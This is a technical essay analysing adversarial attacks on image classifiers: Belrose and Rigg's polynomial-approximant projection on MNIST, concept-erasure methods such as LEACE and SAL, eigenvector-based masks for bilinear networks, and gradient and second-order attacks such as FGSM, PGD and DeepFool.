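The accuracy levels off near chance, whereas gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD can reduce it to zero because they move each image towards a wrong class. The projection removes the information the linear approximant uses to tell digits apart, but doesn't move the image towards any particular wrong class, so the model is still right about one time in ten, as it would be if it gave the same answer for every image.

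### Why only the linear approximant has to fail

The ten directions $u_i$ span all the columns of $\beta$, so $\beta^\top P_{10} = 0$ and

$$\beta^\top P_{10}\,x + c = c$$

for every image $x$. These are the scores that the linear approximant gives to a completely blank image. It therefore predicts the same class for the whole test set, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the images. The MNIST test set contains between 892 and 1,135 examples of each digit out of 10,000, so this accuracy must lie between 8.9% and 11.4%. No experiment is needed to establish it.

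The ReLU network's hidden units, by contrast, receive $W_1P_{10}\,x + b_1$, which still varies from image to image unless every unit's weights lie in the span of the ten deleted directions. Training doesn't enforce this, so the network could keep classifying digits correctly by using features that the linear approximant doesn't capture.

A small network shows that this can happen even when the linear fit is excellent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal inputs, and let

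$$s(x) = 3x_1 + |x_2|.$$

Four ReLU units can compute this function exactly, since $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ and $|x_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The linear approximant is $3x_1 + 0.80$ and explains 96% of the function's variance. Deleting its only direction from the inputs sets $x_1$ to zero. The approximant then returns 0.80 for every input, but the network still returns $|x_2|$. If the two classes differed in the size of $x_2$, the network could still separate them after the deletion.

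The projection doesn't guarantee that the quadratic approximant will fail either. Its score for a class becomes $x^\top P_{10} A P_{10}\,x + w^\top P_{10}\,x + c$, and the matrix $A$ can have large coefficients outside the ten directions. The failures of the quadratic approximant and the ReLU network are therefore both empirical results. They suggest that neither model could reliably classify these images using products of pixels or more complicated features.

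Belrose and Rigg conclude that the adversarial examples are "provably effective" and credit features of both the linear and the quadratic approximation. The experiment does not fully support either claim. The proof covers only the linear approximant with all ten directions deleted, and they only measured the effect on the ReLU network. The attack they describe uses only the linear coefficients. They mention that eigendecomposition could supply attacks from a quadratic model, but this experiment uses the quadratic approximant only as a target.

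### How large the change is, and what to compare it with

The projection has no perturbation budget, but it does have a size. For one image, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is

$$\|x - P_kx\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^k (u_i^\top x)^2}.$$

Belrose and Rigg don't report this length. An MNIST digit typically has a length of about 9. Ten random directions contain on average 10/784 of an image's squared length, so deleting them changes the image by about 1. Directions that follow the common shapes of digits could contain several times as much. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 permits a change of length up to 7. If the projection reduces accuracy to chance with a change of length 1, it is remarkably efficient for an operation that is the same for every image, but the result would be much less impressive with a change of length 6.

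The paper doesn't compare the projection with FGSM or PGD. Both compute a perturbation for each image to cause an error, so they would probably reduce accuracy more than a projection of the same length. Belrose and Rigg use the projection to test how well the polynomial describes the network, so this alone wouldn't be evidence against the polynomial. But the comparison would show how much of the network's vulnerability the ten shared directions account for.

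There is no control with random directions either, although Belrose had used one two years earlier. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same dimension, which raised the models' loss by at most 0.09 bits per byte of text. Their own method raised it by 1.04 to 2.93. They could therefore attribute the damage to the particular directions deleted rather than to the loss of a few dimensions.

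On MNIST, ten random directions contain so little of an image that deleting them would very likely leave the network's accuracy almost unchanged. This control should still be run, but it is too easy to pass to be strong evidence. A harder control would delete random combinations of the directions along which digits vary most, chosen so that the average length of the change matches that of the attack.

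The projection could also affect the measured accuracy by shifting the mean image. It deletes the whole component $u_i^\top x$, including the part that all images share, so the images shift on average by $-\sum_i (u_i^\top \mu)\,u_i$, where $\mu$ is the mean image. This shift removes no difference between images, but it can change which hidden units are active and favour some classes over others. Replacing $P_kx$ with $\mu + P_k(x-\mu)$ would keep the mean image fixed and delete only the differences between images along the $u_i$. If accuracy fell just as far with this version, the shift would not be the cause.

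### Deleting class means without consulting the network

A more serious objection is that the surrogate may be unnecessary. Handwritten zeros and ones have different average images, and any good digit classifier will make some use of such differences. Deleting the directions that separate the class means might therefore reduce the network's accuracy just as much, and an experimenter can find those directions from labelled images without looking at the network.

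*LEACE* provides the theory for this alternative. It studies how to alter data so that no linear classifier can detect some property, here the digit. The data *linearly guard* the labels if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. The paper's central theorem is that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on the images of a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. A linear predictor's average score for a class is its score for the class's mean image. If every class has the same mean image, this score is the same for all classes, so the predictor does no better than one that always outputs that score.

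The theorem concerns average loss, so accuracy can still exceed chance. Suppose one class has scores 1, 1 and −2, and another has −1, −1 and 2. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies two thirds of the cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that even when group means are equal, a linear score can still be informative by AUROC, which measures how well scores rank members of one group above members of another.

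An orthogonal projection can equalise the class means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method older than LEACE, computes the covariance matrix between pixels and labels and projects out its left singular vectors. *LEACE* shows that if SAL removes all of them, the result linearly guards the labels. SAL's formula has the same form as $P_k$, with the covariance matrix in place of $\beta$. For ten digits, SAL removes at most nine directions, because the differences between the class means and the overall mean, weighted by class frequency, add up to zero.

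LEACE itself makes a smaller change. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the pixels, $C$ the covariance between pixels and labels, and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ the transformation that gives the pixels equal variance in all directions. Then

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $WC$. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take its place.) Among all affine transformations that equalise the class means, this one has the smallest mean squared change. It is usually an oblique projection, meaning that the direction in which it moves an image need not be perpendicular to the subspace where the image ends up.

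An example with two pixels shows how these operations differ from Belrose and Rigg's. Let the label $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $n$ be standard normal noise, and let the image be

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The linear classifier $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label perfectly, so its coefficients are $(1, -1)$. The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so they differ only in the first pixel. Working through the three operations gives:

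| Operation | Resulting image | Mean squared change | Accuracy of the original classifier | Accuracy of the best new linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(z+n,\ n)$ | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting the classifier's own direction | $(z/2+n,\ z/2+n)$ | 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| SAL | $(0,\ n)$ | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | 1 | 50% | 50% |

SAL, LEACE, and deleting the classifier's own direction all reduce the original classifier to chance, so we can't tell from its failure which operation was used. Deleting only that direction leaves label information in the image that a newly trained linear classifier can use, while SAL and LEACE remove everything that a linear classifier could use here.

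Belrose and Rigg's projection disables their linear approximant but doesn't necessarily equalise the digits' class means. The least-squares formula for $\beta$ multiplies the covariance between pixels and scores by the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix, so the columns of $\beta$ generally point in different directions from the differences between class means, even if the network's scores match the labels exactly. The projection resembles a single round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes its directions. When *LEACE* applied INLP to part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

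A quick follow-up would be to train a new linear classifier on the projected digits. If it does well, the digits still contain linear information about their class, and the original network failed because it depended on the directions that Belrose and Rigg deleted. That result would fit their interpretation better than the alternative, that the projection removed the differences between the classes.

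### What experiments on class statistics suggest

The legibility of the digits doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because an operation computed from the labels alone can also leave pictures intelligible. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, applied LEACE directly to the pixels of CIFAR-10, street photographs of house numbers, and CIFARNet, a set of larger photographs with classes similar to CIFAR-10's. A ship from CIFARNet remained easy to recognise afterwards.

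They then trained new networks on the altered images. They measured how hard the images were to learn from by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. On CIFAR-10 images with normalised pixel values, LEACE increased this area by about 19% for an MLP but by only 2% for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. The networks still learned, so equalising the class means had not removed all the information that identifies the classes.

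This leaves open how a label-based deletion would affect the trained digit classifier. The network might rely so heavily on differences between class means that it fails. Or it might keep some accuracy by using products of pixels, which become important to it after the first pass through the training data. Quirke and Belrose's experiment can't show which, because their networks could adapt to the altered images during training.

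Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on ordinary images and altered only the test images, using a formula that depends on the data alone to match the mean and covariance of one class to those of another. If a network classifies cat images altered to match trucks as trucks, it is relying on these statistics. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2 assigned over 40% of the altered images to the target class after about 1,000 training steps. The networks responded less to the alterations later in training.

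The later decline was small on MNIST, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to how well each class's mean and covariance describe the digits. The result favours the class-mean explanation because trained digit classifiers remain sensitive to changes that an experimenter can compute without the network. But the experiment used larger convolutional and transformer networks, changed covariances as well as means, and moved images towards another class, whereas the projection only removes components from them. Tramèr and colleagues' perturbations along differences between class means raise the same issue for bounded attacks.

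### What the match supports, and how to decide

Even if class means turn out to explain the effect, Belrose and Rigg's result still counts in favour of their approximants. They fitted both polynomials on a Gaussian mixture whose images vary along all the directions that matter to the linear approximant. The projection removes all variation along the deleted directions, so the altered images differ systematically from anything in that mixture.

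The approximants still tracked the network's accuracy after both partial and complete deletion. The quadratic approximant's agreement is particularly informative because its failure doesn't follow from the algebra. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the approximants predict how the network's accuracy responds to this kind of change. It doesn't show that the approximants were needed to find an effective change, or that they would predict the response to other kinds of change.

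The size of the drop may also exaggerate how much the network depends on the deleted directions. In the language models, SAL's orthogonal projections raised the loss by 2.54 to 4.07 bits per byte, considerably more than LEACE did. *LEACE* attributes the difference to damage to other useful features, and concludes that the experiment would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if it had used only SAL. Belrose and Rigg's projection is also orthogonal, so it may disturb features correlated with the ones it targets.

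The deciding control would apply SAL to the same test images and measure the accuracy of the same trained network without retraining. The projection should use labels from the training set, and the comparison should match the number of deleted directions and the average length of the change. A useful variant would calculate $\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x, z]$, where $z$ is now the ten-class labels, and delete its singular directions. This differs from Belrose and Rigg's attack only in using labels instead of the network's scores.

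If these projections reduced accuracy as quickly as the original attack, the approximant would have added nothing to the attack beyond what the labelled images already provide. If they reduced accuracy much more slowly, the coefficients would contain information about this network that the class statistics lack. A close result would be harder to interpret, because an accurate classifier's scores resemble the labels, so the two methods may delete largely the same directions. In that case, one could train several networks from different random starting weights and delete each network's directions from the images given to the others. If a network lost more accuracy when its own directions were deleted than when any other network's were, its approximant would have captured something specific to that network.

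## Perturbations built from the eigenvectors of a quadratic network

Belrose and Rigg's projection can succeed against a ReLU network only if the polynomial describes the network and changes that cause errors can be found from its coefficients. Researchers can study the second condition alone in a network with a bilinear layer, because each of its class scores is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the pixels. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on MNIST, then built perturbations from the weights without computing gradients or running the network on any images.

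### A network whose scores are exactly quadratic

Where a ReLU unit acts on one weighted sum of its inputs, a bilinear unit multiplies two. If unit $j$ has weight vectors $a_j$ and $b_j$, and contributes to class $k$ with output weight $p_{kj}$, the score is

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j p_{kj}\,(a_j^\top x)(b_j^\top x) = x^\top \Big(\sum_j p_{kj}\, a_j b_j^\top\Big)\, x.$$

The matrix in brackets is the interaction matrix for class $k$. It usually isn't symmetric, but any matrix $B$ satisfies $x^\top B x = x^\top B^\top x$, so averaging it with its transpose leaves the score unchanged:

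$$s_k(x) = x^\top Q_k\, x, \qquad Q_k = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_{kj}\,(a_j b_j^\top + b_j a_j^\top).$$

Take a single unit with $a = (2, 1)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and output weight 1. Its output is $(2x_1 + x_2)(x_1 + 2x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$, and

$$ab^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{aligned} \lambda_1 &= 4.5, & v_1 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \\ \lambda_2 &= -0.5, & v_2 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1). \end{aligned}$$

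A bilinear unit's two eigenvalues are $\tfrac12(a^\top b \pm \|a\|\|b\|)$. Unless $a$ and $b$ are parallel, one is positive and the other negative, so each unit has one direction that raises the score and another that lowers it. In a quadratic approximation fitted to Gaussian inputs, a ReLU unit contributes only a multiple of $ww^\top$, and so only one direction.

The main MNIST network consists of a linear embedding that turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer with 512 units, and a linear head that produces the ten scores. Pearce and colleagues leave out biases, so the scores have no linear or constant terms. Doubling the brightness of an image therefore multiplies all ten scores by four and doesn't change the prediction. The same analysis applies to a network with biases if the input includes an extra entry that always equals 1.

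Bilinear layers are also practical outside image classification. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers in a small language model reached essentially the same loss as SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current language models, after the same training time. SwiGLU needed about 6% less data.

### The eigenvectors of a digit

Without linear or constant terms, each score is a weighted sum of squares, $s_k(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$. Pearce and colleagues decompose the matrix in the 512-dimensional embedding space and use the embedding weights to turn each eigenvector into a pattern of pixels. Below, $v_i$ is this pixel pattern rescaled to length one, and $\lambda_i$ is adjusted to match. A pattern contributes strongly to the score if the image overlaps with its positive region or its negative region, but overlap with both cancels.

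Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors respond to shapes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The leading eigenvectors therefore contain most of what the network uses to classify real digits.

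A test with a known answer supports this reading. In a public interpretability challenge, a network had to label an MNIST image "true" if it resembled a target image of a handwritten 1 or that image's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network with biases on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes the similarity to the target. One eigenvector suffices because the network squares this similarity, which gives the target and its negative the same value.

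### Isolating one eigenvector

The obvious attack, adding a multiple of a digit's leading eigenvector to every image, may also raise the scores of other digits, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. A 3 and an 8 share curves on the right, for instance, so an eigenvector that raises the score for 3 may also raise the score for 8. This overlap is possible because each digit has its own matrix, and the spectral theorem only makes eigenvectors of the same matrix perpendicular.

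Pearce and colleagues therefore use the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Stack the chosen patterns as the rows of a matrix $V$. If none of them is a combination of the others, the columns $m_i$ of

$$V^+ = V^\top (VV^\top)^{-1} \qquad \text{satisfy} \qquad v_j^\top m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each pattern $v_i$ has an adversarial mask $m_i$. Adding $c\,m_i$ to an image changes the image's overlap with $v_i$ by $c$ and leaves its overlap with every other pattern in the set unchanged. The mask is the shortest vector with this property.

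With two pixels, let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding $v_1$ would also raise the overlap with $v_2$ by 0.6. The mask $m_1 = (1, -0.75)$ leaves the overlap with $v_2$ unchanged, but its length is 1.25 instead of 1. If the cosine similarity were 0.95, the mask would need a length of 3.2. Isolating a pattern therefore uses more of the perturbation budget, especially when the patterns are nearly parallel.

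The set $V$ contains the "top 10 positive" eigenvectors, but the paper doesn't state whether these belong to one digit or several. If they all belonged to the digit 3, for example, the mask would offer no protection against raising the score for 8. Using eigenvectors from several digits would offer some protection and would fit the stated aim of not activating other digits' eigenvectors. In either case, the mask controls only ten of several thousand terms, and the others can still change.

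### Why one mask works on many images

Suppose the attacker adds $c\,m$ to an image, where $m$ is the mask for a pattern $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Since $v^\top m = 1$, the chosen term changes by

$$\lambda\,(v^\top x + c)^2 - \lambda\,(v^\top x)^2 = \lambda\,(2c\,v^\top x + c^2).$$

The first part depends on the image and can have either sign. The second part, $\lambda c^2$, is the same for every image and is positive whenever $\lambda$ is. If $v^\top x = -0.1$ and $c = 0.3$, the first part is $-0.06\lambda$ and the second is $0.09\lambda$, so the term still rises by $0.03\lambda$. If $v^\top x = 0.1$ instead, it rises by $0.15\lambda$.

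For positive $c$, the term rises on every image with $v^\top x > -c/2$. An attacker can therefore raise the term on all images in the dataset, without looking at any of them, by making $c$ more than twice the magnitude of the most negative overlap. This may require a large mask. An MNIST digit typically has length 9, so its overlap with a unit pattern could well be $-2$, and $c$ would have to exceed 4. An attacker who can see the image can do better by giving $c$ the same sign as $v^\top x$, which makes both parts of the change positive.

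A gradient computed at the clean image captures only the first part. When $v^\top x = 0$, the gradient of this term is zero, so a single gradient step would miss a direction in which the score rises whichever way the image moves along it.

Raising one term isn't enough to change the prediction. For that, the score of the adversarial digit $t$ has to overtake the score of the correct digit $y$. The gap between them changes by

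$$2c\,x^\top (Q_t - Q_y)\,m + c^2\, m^\top (Q_t - Q_y)\,m.$$

The second part is again the same for every image of digit $y$. An attacker can calculate it for all nine values of $y$ from the weights alone, and so predict which digits the mask will move most easily. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page about the method, points out that the difference of two interaction matrices is also symmetric and has its own eigenvectors. The leading eigenvector of $Q_t - Q_y$, computed directly in pixel space, gives the largest image-independent gain for a mask of fixed length. But this eigenvector is specific to one pair of digits, and a mask for the whole dataset has to work on all nine values of $y$.

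A mask could also be built from a negative eigenvector of the correct digit, which would lower that digit's score instead of raising another's. Pearce and colleagues don't build masks this way, but it could be effective, because the largest negative eigenvalue they show for the digit 5 is $-0.18$, and the largest positive one is $0.14$. They also describe a badly drawn 5 that raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly mainly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

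The absence of biases has a further consequence for large masks. Multiplying an input by $c$ multiplies every score by $c^2$, so

$$s_k(x + c\,m) = c^2\, s_k(m + x/c).$$

As $c$ grows, $x/c$ approaches zero, and the network assigns every image to the class it would assign to the mask alone. This happens with any mask, even a random one, unless two classes tie. A fall in accuracy is therefore informative only if the mask is moderate in size or a random mask of the same size does less damage.

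### The two experiments

For the first experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 and built masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3. As a baseline, they randomly shuffled each mask's pixels. Averaged over the three eigenvectors, accuracy on the masked images fell "significantly more" than with the shuffled masks, and the network more often misclassified images as a 3. The text does not quantify either effect or give a value for $c$, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its strength under a given budget.

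The eigenvector in Pearce and colleagues' example resembles a 3, but the mask doesn't. If the mask looked like a faint 3, adding it to an image could change the label a person would give the image. Eigenvectors of one digit are perpendicular in the embedding space, so if the set $V$ came from one digit and they worked in that space, each mask would equal its eigenvector. So either $V$ includes eigenvectors of several digits, or they worked with the pixel patterns, which the embedding can make overlap.

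Shuffling the mask's pixels preserves their values, so the baseline has the same $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ size as the mask. This rules out size alone as the explanation, which the projection experiment on the ReLU network did not do. But shuffling also breaks any smooth shapes in the mask into speckle, much like the noise this network had learned to ignore. A harder baseline would shift or mirror the mask, which mostly preserves its smoothness. Another would use the difference between the average 3 and the overall average image, scaled to the same length, to check whether the weights contribute anything that labelled images don't.

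Training with noise may be a weaker defence than the length of the noise suggests, because random noise spreads over all directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each of 784 pixels has a length of about 4.2, almost half that of a digit, but its component along any one unit pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.15. If an isolated pattern has a mask of length 1.25, scaling the mask by $c = 0.6$ gives it a length of 0.75 and shifts the overlap by 0.6, or four standard deviations. The training noise would almost never shift the overlap that far, although the noise is more than five times as long as the mask.

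The second experiment attacked a network trained without regularisation. *Weight-based Decomposition* had already noted that the eigenvectors of such networks have large values on pixels near the border, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues restricted the masks to pixels at the outer edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of samples. These masks again lowered accuracy and increased misclassification as the adversarial digit more than random masks did.

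Border pixels are vulnerable because of how networks learn. When a pixel is zero, every term that contains it is zero, and so is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding weights attached to it. If the pixel is black in every training image, the data never changes those weights. If it is active in only a handful of images, those images alone determine how the weights change. Adding noise makes every pixel vary in every image, so training can reduce unhelpful weights. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) had earlier shown the same weakness by deliberately making networks more vulnerable. It connects the vulnerability to fully connected layers that respond strongly to components with little variance in the data.

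Ordinary test accuracy hardly reveals this flaw. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks with increasing amounts of noise. The one trained without noise reached 97.6%, and the others scored between 97.2% and 98.1%. Looking at the eigenvectors revealed the flaw and led directly to an attack. This experiment is also the more convincing of the two as a demonstration of adversarial examples, because the mask leaves the middle of the image untouched and a person can still read the digit.

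Pearce and colleagues compare their masks to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but can be disrupted by small changes. The comparison suits the first experiment better than the second, because pixels that are active in under 1% of images can't contribute much to prediction.

### Similar eigenvectors in retrained networks

Both experiments apply the masks to the same network whose weights were used to build them. To test whether different training runs produce similar eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 30 to 1,000 dimensions. The leading eigenvectors of networks of the same size had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity tended to increase with network size. *Weight-based Decomposition* instead matched each eigenvector of a 300-dimensional network to the most similar one in other networks. The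 similarity was around 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit in networks of the same size, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in 30-dimensional networks.

These figures suggest that an attack could transfer between training runs. Suppose an attacker adds $c\,v$ to an image, where $v$ is the unit eigenvector of the first network, and the second network has a corresponding eigenvector $v'$ with $v^\top v' = \rho$ and eigenvalue $\lambda'$. The term in the second network changes by

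$$\lambda'\,(2\rho c\,v'^\top x + \rho^2c^2).$$

The image-independent part is 72% as large as it would be with a perfect match when $\rho = 0.85$, and 30% as large when $\rho = 0.55$.

Transfer is less predictable for the pseudoinverse masks. Each mask is $m = v + d$, where $d$ is the part perpendicular to $v$ that cancels the overlap with other patterns. The second network's eigenvector $v'$ may also overlap with $d$. With $\rho = 0.85$, the effect on $v'$ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.25 times $c$ for a mask of length 1.25, and from $-0.06$ to 1.76 times $c$ for a mask of length 2. The mask also no longer leaves the second network's other patterns unchanged. The more the pseudoinverse has to correct for overlap in the first network, the less well the similarity of the eigenvectors predicts transfer.

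Border masks may transfer worst, because their strength comes from weights that few training images influence, and such weights should depend heavily on their random starting values. The high similarities don't contradict this, because Pearce and colleagues' standard training includes noise, which suppresses large weights at the border. If border masks did transfer between unregularised networks, the likely cause would be the few unusual images in both training sets.

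Pearce and colleagues did not test masks from one run on another, although they had already trained the networks needed. They could build masks from each run, apply them to the other four, and compare the transfer rates of plain eigenvectors, pseudoinverse masks and border masks of equal length.

### From bilinear networks back to ReLU

The masks' success shows that eigenvectors can be used to build attacks when the quadratic polynomial matches the network exactly. Belrose and Rigg attacked a ReLU network using only linear coefficients. Neither their paper nor the one on the masks uses the eigenvectors of a fitted quadratic to attack the ReLU network it approximates.

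The image-independent gain $\lambda c^2$ would be less reliable for a ReLU network. Its scores are piecewise linear, so along any straight line they eventually grow in proportion to $c$, not $c^2$. For example, the quadratic approximant of $|z|$ for a standard normal input is $0.40 + 0.40z^2$. Starting from $z = 0$, a step of 0.3 raises the approximant by 0.04 but the network by 0.3, while a step of 6 raises the approximant by 14 but the network by only 6. The approximant correctly predicts a gain on both sides of zero but gets its size wrong, so an attacker would have to choose $c$ by testing on the network. The calculation would also have to include the fitted approximant's linear terms.

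Border pixels would be a good first target for perturbations. Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fit starts from standard normal inputs, in which border pixels vary as much as any others. In the digit images, border pixels are nearly always black and barely affect the later fine-tuning, so the approximant should retain any large border weights the ReLU network has. People could still read the digits under a mask built from these weights, even if it misled the network.

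## Gradient attacks and second-order attacks as local polynomial models

Belrose and Rigg's projection and the masks for bilinear networks each come from one polynomial that covers every image. FGSM and PGD instead use polynomials that describe the loss near a single image. If we write these attacks as small optimisation problems, we can ask what a quadratic term would add.

### FGSM as the optimum of a linear model

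Near a clean image $x$, the first-order Taylor model of the loss is $L(x) + g^\top r$, where $g$ is the gradient. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker choose every entry of $r$ separately between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The product $g_ir_i$ is largest at $r_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, where it equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Adding up the pixels gives

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g^\top r = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1.$$

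The FGSM step reaches this maximum. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression in *SOAR* and use it as a penalty during training. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the maximum is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

The gain comes from adding many small changes, each with a sign that matches the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the gradient has magnitude 0.01 at each value and the budget is 8/255, FGSM raises the linear model by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by about 0.017.

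FGSM's single step is optimal only for the linear model. Ma and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.54% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 21.59%, while PGD with 20 steps reduced it to 0.14%. The network therefore still classified about a fifth of the images correctly after the single step, but PGD fooled it on nearly all of those.

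### Rebuilding the linear model at every step

Each PGD iteration builds a new linear model at the current point. The step $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ maximizes that model within a box of half-width $\alpha$. The model therefore only has to be accurate over a distance of $\alpha$, which was 2/255 in Ma and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the perturbation budget.

PGD also responds to curvature without computing a Hessian. After a perturbation $r$, the gradient is approximately $g + Hr$, so the next step reflects how the slope has changed. In these tests, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy almost as much as 1,000 steps did. A network trained on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 50.96% under FGSM, 42.86% under 20 steps of PGD and 42.17% under 1,000 steps.

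DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, uses linear models to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Let $F_k$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class $k$. If $F_k$ were linear, the shortest $\ell_2$ step to the boundary between the two classes would be

$$r_k = -\frac{F_k(x)}{\|\nabla F_k(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla F_k(x).$$

DeepFool computes this step for every other class, takes the shortest, and repeats from the new point until the prediction changes. In one dimension, this is Newton's method. Suppose the gap at distance $z$ from the clean image is $e^{-z} - 0.5$. The first step has length 0.5 and leaves a gap of 0.107. The second has length 0.176 and leaves a gap of 0.009 at $z = 0.676$, close to the boundary at $z = 0.693$.

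With a global linear surrogate, the attacker can compute every perturbation before seeing any image. If $\beta_y$ and $\beta_t$ are the coefficient vectors for the correct class and another class, the surrogate's score gap has the gradient $\beta_t - \beta_y$ everywhere, so the best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation for that pair is always $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_t - \beta_y)$. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so the attacker needs to store only 90 perturbations. An attack can instead use the gradient of the surrogate's cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is a weighted sum of these differences. The weights vary with the image, but the gradient always lies in the same space of at most nine dimensions.

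A global surrogate is less accurate near the image, where its slope can be quite different from the network's. The gradient of a global quadratic surrogate $x^\top Ax + w^\top x + c$ is $2Ax + w$, so it can vary somewhat with $x$. The attacker can compute this gradient with one matrix multiplication and no further access to the network.

### Adding the quadratic term

The second-order attack keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion:

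$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\; g^\top r + \tfrac12\, r^\top H r.$$

Numerical analysts call this a trust-region problem. A vector $r$ of length $\varepsilon$ solves it if there is a number $\mu \ge 0$, at least as large as every eigenvalue of $H$, such that

$$(\mu I - H)\,r = g.$$

To see why, rewrite the objective for any other perturbation $r'$ within the budget as

$$\Big[g^\top r' - \tfrac12\, r'^\top(\mu I - H)\,r'\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mu\|r'\|_2^2.$$

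The bracket is concave in $r'$ because $\mu I - H$ has no negative eigenvalues, and it reaches its maximum at $r' = r$. The last term is at most $\tfrac12\mu\varepsilon^2$, which $r$ attains, so no $r'$ can do better than $r$. If $H$ has only negative eigenvalues, the best point may instead lie inside the budget, with $\mu = 0$.

The solution has components $r_i = g_i/(\mu - \lambda_i)$ along the eigenvectors of $H$. When the budget is small, $\mu$ is much larger than the eigenvalues, so $r$ points nearly along the gradient. As the budget grows, $\mu$ falls towards the largest eigenvalue and $r$ turns towards its eigenvector. If the gradient has no component along that eigenvector, $\mu$ stops at the eigenvalue, and any remaining length in the budget goes along the eigenvector, in either direction.

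If $g = (1, 0)$ and $H = \mathrm{diag}(0, 4)$, the model's gain is $r_1 + 2r_2^2$. The gradient points along the first pixel's axis, and all the curvature is along the second's.

| $\ell_2$ budget | Best perturbation | Its gain | Gain along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, ±0.433) | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.25, ±0.968) | 2.125 | 1 |

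The gradient direction is optimal up to a budget of 0.25. Above that, the change to the first pixel stays at 0.25 and the rest of the budget goes to the second pixel. At a budget of 1, the best perturbation gains more than twice as much as the gradient step.

As in the bilinear network, gradient ascent from the clean image can miss such a gain. Here the second entry of the gradient, $4r_2$, stays zero after every step along the first pixel. Each step enlarges any nonzero $r_2$, so PGD with random starts can find the second-order optimum without computing the Hessian. A method that builds its perturbation only from $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on would fail here, since $Hg = 0$.

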